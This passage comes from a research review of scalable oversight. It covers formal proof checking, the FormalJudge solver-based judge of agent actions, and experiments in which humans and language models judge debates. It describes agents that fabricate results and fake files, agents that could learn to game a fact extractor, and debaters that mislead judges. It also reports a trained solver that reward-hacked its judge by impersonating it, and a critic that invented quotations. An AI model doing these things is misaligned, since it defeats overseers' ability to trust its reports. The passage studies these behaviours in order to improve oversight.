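Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. In another place, the paper and the Lean code have different bounds and different arguments for them. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof contains an error, and they agree that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who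 used the paper's stronger lemma elsewhere would be relying on a result that the kernel never checked.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops), which no program can solve. Because this result covers all possible texts, particular arguments can still be translated well, but no program can determine for every translation whether it is faithful.

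### Where FormalJudge relies on a language model

Most oversight is about what an AI agent did, and the record of that is seldom formal. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FormalJudge*, try to bring such records within reach of a solver. Their system judges an agent's actions in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the user's request down into small questions about the record.
2. Ordinary code reads off the answers where the record is structured, and the language model answers the rest.
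3. The system writes the answers and the requirements as a specification in Dafny, a language for verified programs.
4. Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas, determines whether the answers satisfy the requirements.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on a budget of $800 and says that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel from March 15. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel starts a day early, so the solver rejects the trip.

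Zhou and colleagues compared this with a language model that judges the record directly, and with one that can write and run Python scripts to check it. The judge was Claude Opus 4.5 in each case. The accuracies below are averages over the seven agents in their results.

| Benchmark | What the judge has to detect | Direct judgement | With Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | unsafe behaviour | 60% | 66% | 76% |
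| VitaBench | broken requirements | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Deceivers | invented results | 65% | 75% | 94% |

In a further test on deception, the accuracy of language models judging directly fell from 78–85% on agents with 7 billion parameters to 62–71% on agents with 72 billion. FormalJudge stayed above 90% even when the judge had 7 billion parameters and the agent had 72 billion. This is encouraging because scalable oversight is about weaker judges overseeing stronger agents.

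It is less clear what the accuracies measure. The "correct" verdicts came from a majority vote of three language models, each of which judged every record three times. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the main comparison. If an agent's deception fooled most of the voters, a judge that detected it would be marked wrong. Zhou and colleagues themselves argue that language models that judge other language models tend to share their errors.

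The solver's part is sound, but its conclusion is conditional. Let F₁, …, Fₙ be the extracted facts. The solver proves

F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ … ∧ Fₙ → the trip breaks a requirement,

and the judge can draw the conclusion only if the facts are right. For each fact that the language model supplied, the judge has only that model's word. If a verdict depends on 20 such facts and the model gets each one right with an independent probability of 98%, all 20 are right only 67% of the time. Zhou and colleagues say that most of the remaining errors come from extracting the facts and from breaking down the request.

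The Paris example contains an error of the second kind. The user wanted the hotel to start on the day of arrival, but the formula requires only that it start on that day or later. The solver would therefore certify a trip with a hotel booked from March 20, even though the user would have no room for four nights.

The agent's explanations can't affect the solver, because the solver receives only facts from the agent's actions and their results. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe the system as immune to persuasion, but a language model still has to read the record and decide whether a file is real, and agents in the deception benchmark create fake files.

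They also argue that Python scripts do worse because a script tests particular cases while a Dafny proof covers all possible inputs. But the facts extracted in this system are constants, so there is only one case, and Python can verify that 750 is at most 800 just as well. The advantage over Python may come mainly from asking the language model many small questions instead of one big one. The experiment can't settle this, because none of the other judges received the same small questions.

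Agents can also use the specification to find out what to fix. Zhou and colleagues gave agents the Dafny specification and the list of violations, and let them revise their answers. After three rounds, the safety score of Claude Opus 4.5 had risen from 70.7% to 99.8%, and that of a model with 7 billion parameters from 30.8% to 49.4%. An honest agent can use this feedback to correct real mistakes, but a dishonest one could use it to learn which facts the extractor looks for and revise its record until the extractor reports them.

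## How real judges perform in debate experiments

A debate judge seldom has a solver to reason for it, so to learn from a debate it must draw the right consequences from what it accepts, as the logics assume it does. It must also discount statements that nobody has verified and interpret an opponent's silence correctly. If it gives a probability, it should be *calibrated*, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Researchers have tested people and language models on these skills, mostly by comparing debate with consultancy.

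### Judges before and after a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew much about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only supported exploratory research into them. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate or heard from a single consultant, and chose again. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no documents that the judges couldn't see, but they knew far more about the topics.

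| What the judge got | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| a debate (and later a discussion with other people) | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| a debate (and later a discussion with two language models) | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the first change is statistically significant, and it probably overstates the effect. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, for whom 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. They had also started unusually badly, so guessing again might have raised their score even without the debate. But across the three debate groups combined, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is hard to attribute to chance. Debate seems to have helped these people a little, while the discussions afterwards added almost nothing.

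Carro and colleagues also tested directly whether judges draw further conclusions from what they concluded in a debate. After the debate about policy in the 1970s, for example, they could ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. This should be easier for someone who had concluded that supersonic airliners existed. People answered such related questions correctly 58.4% of the time, nearly the same as for the debated questions, though this too is not significantly above chance.

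The AI judges started from a very different position, because they already knew most of the answers.

| AI judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are significant. The larger models had little room to improve, and they still ended far ahead of the people. Gemma's loss is more worrying, because it gave up many right answers after reading the speeches. True announcements can never make a judge lose its knowledge of a plain fact, but half the speeches in these debates defended a falsehood.

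In another condition, the experimenters instructed the AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy among the Claude Sonnet 4 judges given a false belief fell from 13% to 8% after the debate. This apparent stubbornness may just be the model playing the role it was given.

### When checking facts makes a judge worse

In a small experiment with invented continents, a judge that could verify some statements was less safe than one that could verify none, contrary to expectation. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about the continents, using page-long descriptions that the judge couldn't see. The judge could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported a statement, but only a limited number of times. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

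| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

(Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39.)

True answers can only rule out possible worlds, so a perfect reasoner would not do worse on average for having them. When judges went wrong after asking questions, one of the two main causes was an error by the fact-checker. In one case, an honest debater had mentioned a penalty that one party paid "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed". Instead it treated the omission as a denial and answered "no", and the judge held this against the honest side.

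In other debates, the judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, confirmed it, and concluded that this debater had the better case. The judge learned a truth p and inferred m, which does not follow from p. The smaller judge made this mistake more often. The first problem is partly a flaw in the experiment, and a better fact-checker might remove it. The second could affect any judge that checks a few statements and doesn't know which ones matter.

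### Stories the judge cannot read

Most early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters, mostly members of a university debate team, had read the story. The judge saw only their arguments and certified quotations, which on average revealed 3.5% of the text. This is the kind of case that K describes best, since a certified quotation works like a truthful announcement and rules out every possible story that doesn't contain it.

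The human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so the judges had less need of an opposing debater.

These experiments also show how judges use a debater's silence as evidence. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did. Michael and colleagues suggest that in a debate, a claim becomes more credible, even without a quotation, if a well-informed opponent can't refute it. Judges can reasonably draw that inference only if the opponent has had a chance to reply. In a quarter of the debates with wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after the first round, in which the debaters wrote their statements without seeing each other's. In 46% of the debates with wrong verdicts,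 the honest debater failed to use important evidence, so the debater's silence didn't mean that no such evidence existed.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of stories and found a benefit from debate between AIs.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

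Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. The experimenters helped the judges discount unverified statements. They used a tool to mark which quotations were really in the story, and told the judges to trust only those.

According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which helps explain its low score in consultancy. Half the consultants argued for the wrong answer, so a judge that agrees with 90% of them whether or not they are right will be right only half the time. Debate was therefore being compared with consultancy under a very gullible judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also describes evidence that judges agree more with stronger consultants and so become less accurate.

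*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later corrected this comparison. It was the first to show that training models to debate makes judges more accurate; an earlier attempt had found no significant gain. According to the talk, it used a calibrated judge, and debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

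### Problems the judge can see

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with weaker language models as judges, and found that debate beat consultancy on all nine. But on problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

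In these tasks the debaters have no private documents to reveal. On a logic problem, they can help only by doing reasoning that the judge can't do, and under K the judge would have all of that reasoning from the start. The judge must be able to check what the debaters say, and it often failed to. When a consultant could choose which answer to defend, it convinced the judge just as easily when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one.

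*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when an opponent helps the judge. One model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. All three saw the same problem. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Hearing the critic as well as the first model, rather than the first model alone, raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two.

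In the successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, checked for itself in 67–82% of correct verdicts without a critic but only 16–31% with one. It treated the critic's objection as testimony to summarise. Such testimony is a poor substitute for checking if the judge doesn't know when the critic would object, but a counterexample that the judge can run for itself is good evidence whoever supplies it.

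Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. A later account of the project, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds a mathematics task and describes the condition as a threshold of ability that the judge must pass.

Models can also be swayed without any attempt to persuade them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on wrong answers, with and without an explanation. A plain but plausible explanation lowered the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, and deliberate persuasion lowered it by 12.5. Judges accepted answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" 36–39% of the time when a plausible explanation was added, but only 10% of the time when the explanation was empty. The judges were reacting to the content of the explanations, but they gave it far too much weight when it was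 unverified.

### How much a judge's confidence is worth

A judge that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if its confidence shows when to trust it. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Confidence therefore carries some information, but a highly confident verdict may still be wrong one time in four. Keeping only these confident verdicts meant discarding 72% of all verdicts.

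People are often overconfident before anyone has argued with them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 45% of people's initial answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. In one of its experiments, human persuaders did significantly better when arguing for the truth, but language models did not. This is evidence against the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although Khan and colleagues did find that arguing for the truth gave AI debaters an advantage when they faced an opponent.

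Strong prior beliefs make calibration harder. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, citing reference sources they were given. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant. People who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one.

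Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

### Accuracy and the single case

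Suppose that a judge is right in 88% of debates. Very different judges could have this score:

- One has an 88% chance of being right about every question.
- One can work out the answer to 76% of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest.
- One is always right about 88% of the questions and always fooled by the others.

The average doesn't distinguish between the second judge and the third. The second may well know the answer in most cases. The third is dangerous if a dishonest debater can find out what fools it, because it will be wrong on those questions every time.

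A judge may give the right verdict without knowing that it is right. Its accuracy depends on what the debaters wrote in the experiment, but whether it knows the answer also depends on what they could have written.

A perfect record would not settle this either. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment got all 36 of their human debates right between them, but judges with an 8% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. These two also stand out partly because they were chosen afterwards for having the best scores.

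Higher average accuracy matters most when the judge's verdicts are used to train a model, since it can learn from verdicts that are usually right. But training also steers the model toward the verdicts that are wrong.

### Debaters that have learned to win

Supporters of debate can reply that most of these experiments don't test the theory. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters trained against the judge until convergence. Nearly all the AI debaters so far have been general-purpose models instructed to argue for a few short rounds. They had not learned to find the decisive flaw or lead the judge to it.

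The reply is fair, but it also weakens the encouraging results. Michael and colleagues concede that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters played badly. The theory also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formal analyses define correctness by human judgement, so they don't cover cases where a human misjudges a step.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came closer to the conditions of the theory by training both debaters. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge provides the rewards.) One Gemini model both solved competition-style mathematics problems and acted as the critic. The judge was a weaker Gemini model that stayed fixed during training. The solver, critic and judge all saw the same problem, and the experimenters used the correct answers only to measure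 the results.

Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and, more importantly, stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers.

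The reply about short debates also has some support. Rebuttals made no difference for the untrained models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. When the 2026 experiment used a deliberately weakened judge, letting the solver rebut the critic made both the judge and the solver more accurate.

However, the trained critic did not become honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but late in training it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The judge can then learn only from the content of an objection, not from the fact that the critic objects. The critic often invented quotations when paired with the weakened judge, which was easily swayed. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. The experimenters had to limit it to 150 words, which may also prevent it from explaining a subtle error.

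Another test separated finding the truth from getting the judge to accept it. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when the experimenters rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. For the inference from silence, this means that discovery was easier to train than checking, which also depends on the judge.

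This experiment also does not fully meet the theory's conditions. Comparisons between earlier and later versions of the debaters suggest that both had stopped improving, but they may not have reached the best strategies. The theorems that limit the judge's work rely on dividing an argument until only one small claim remains, but this judge still had to assess a whole solution.
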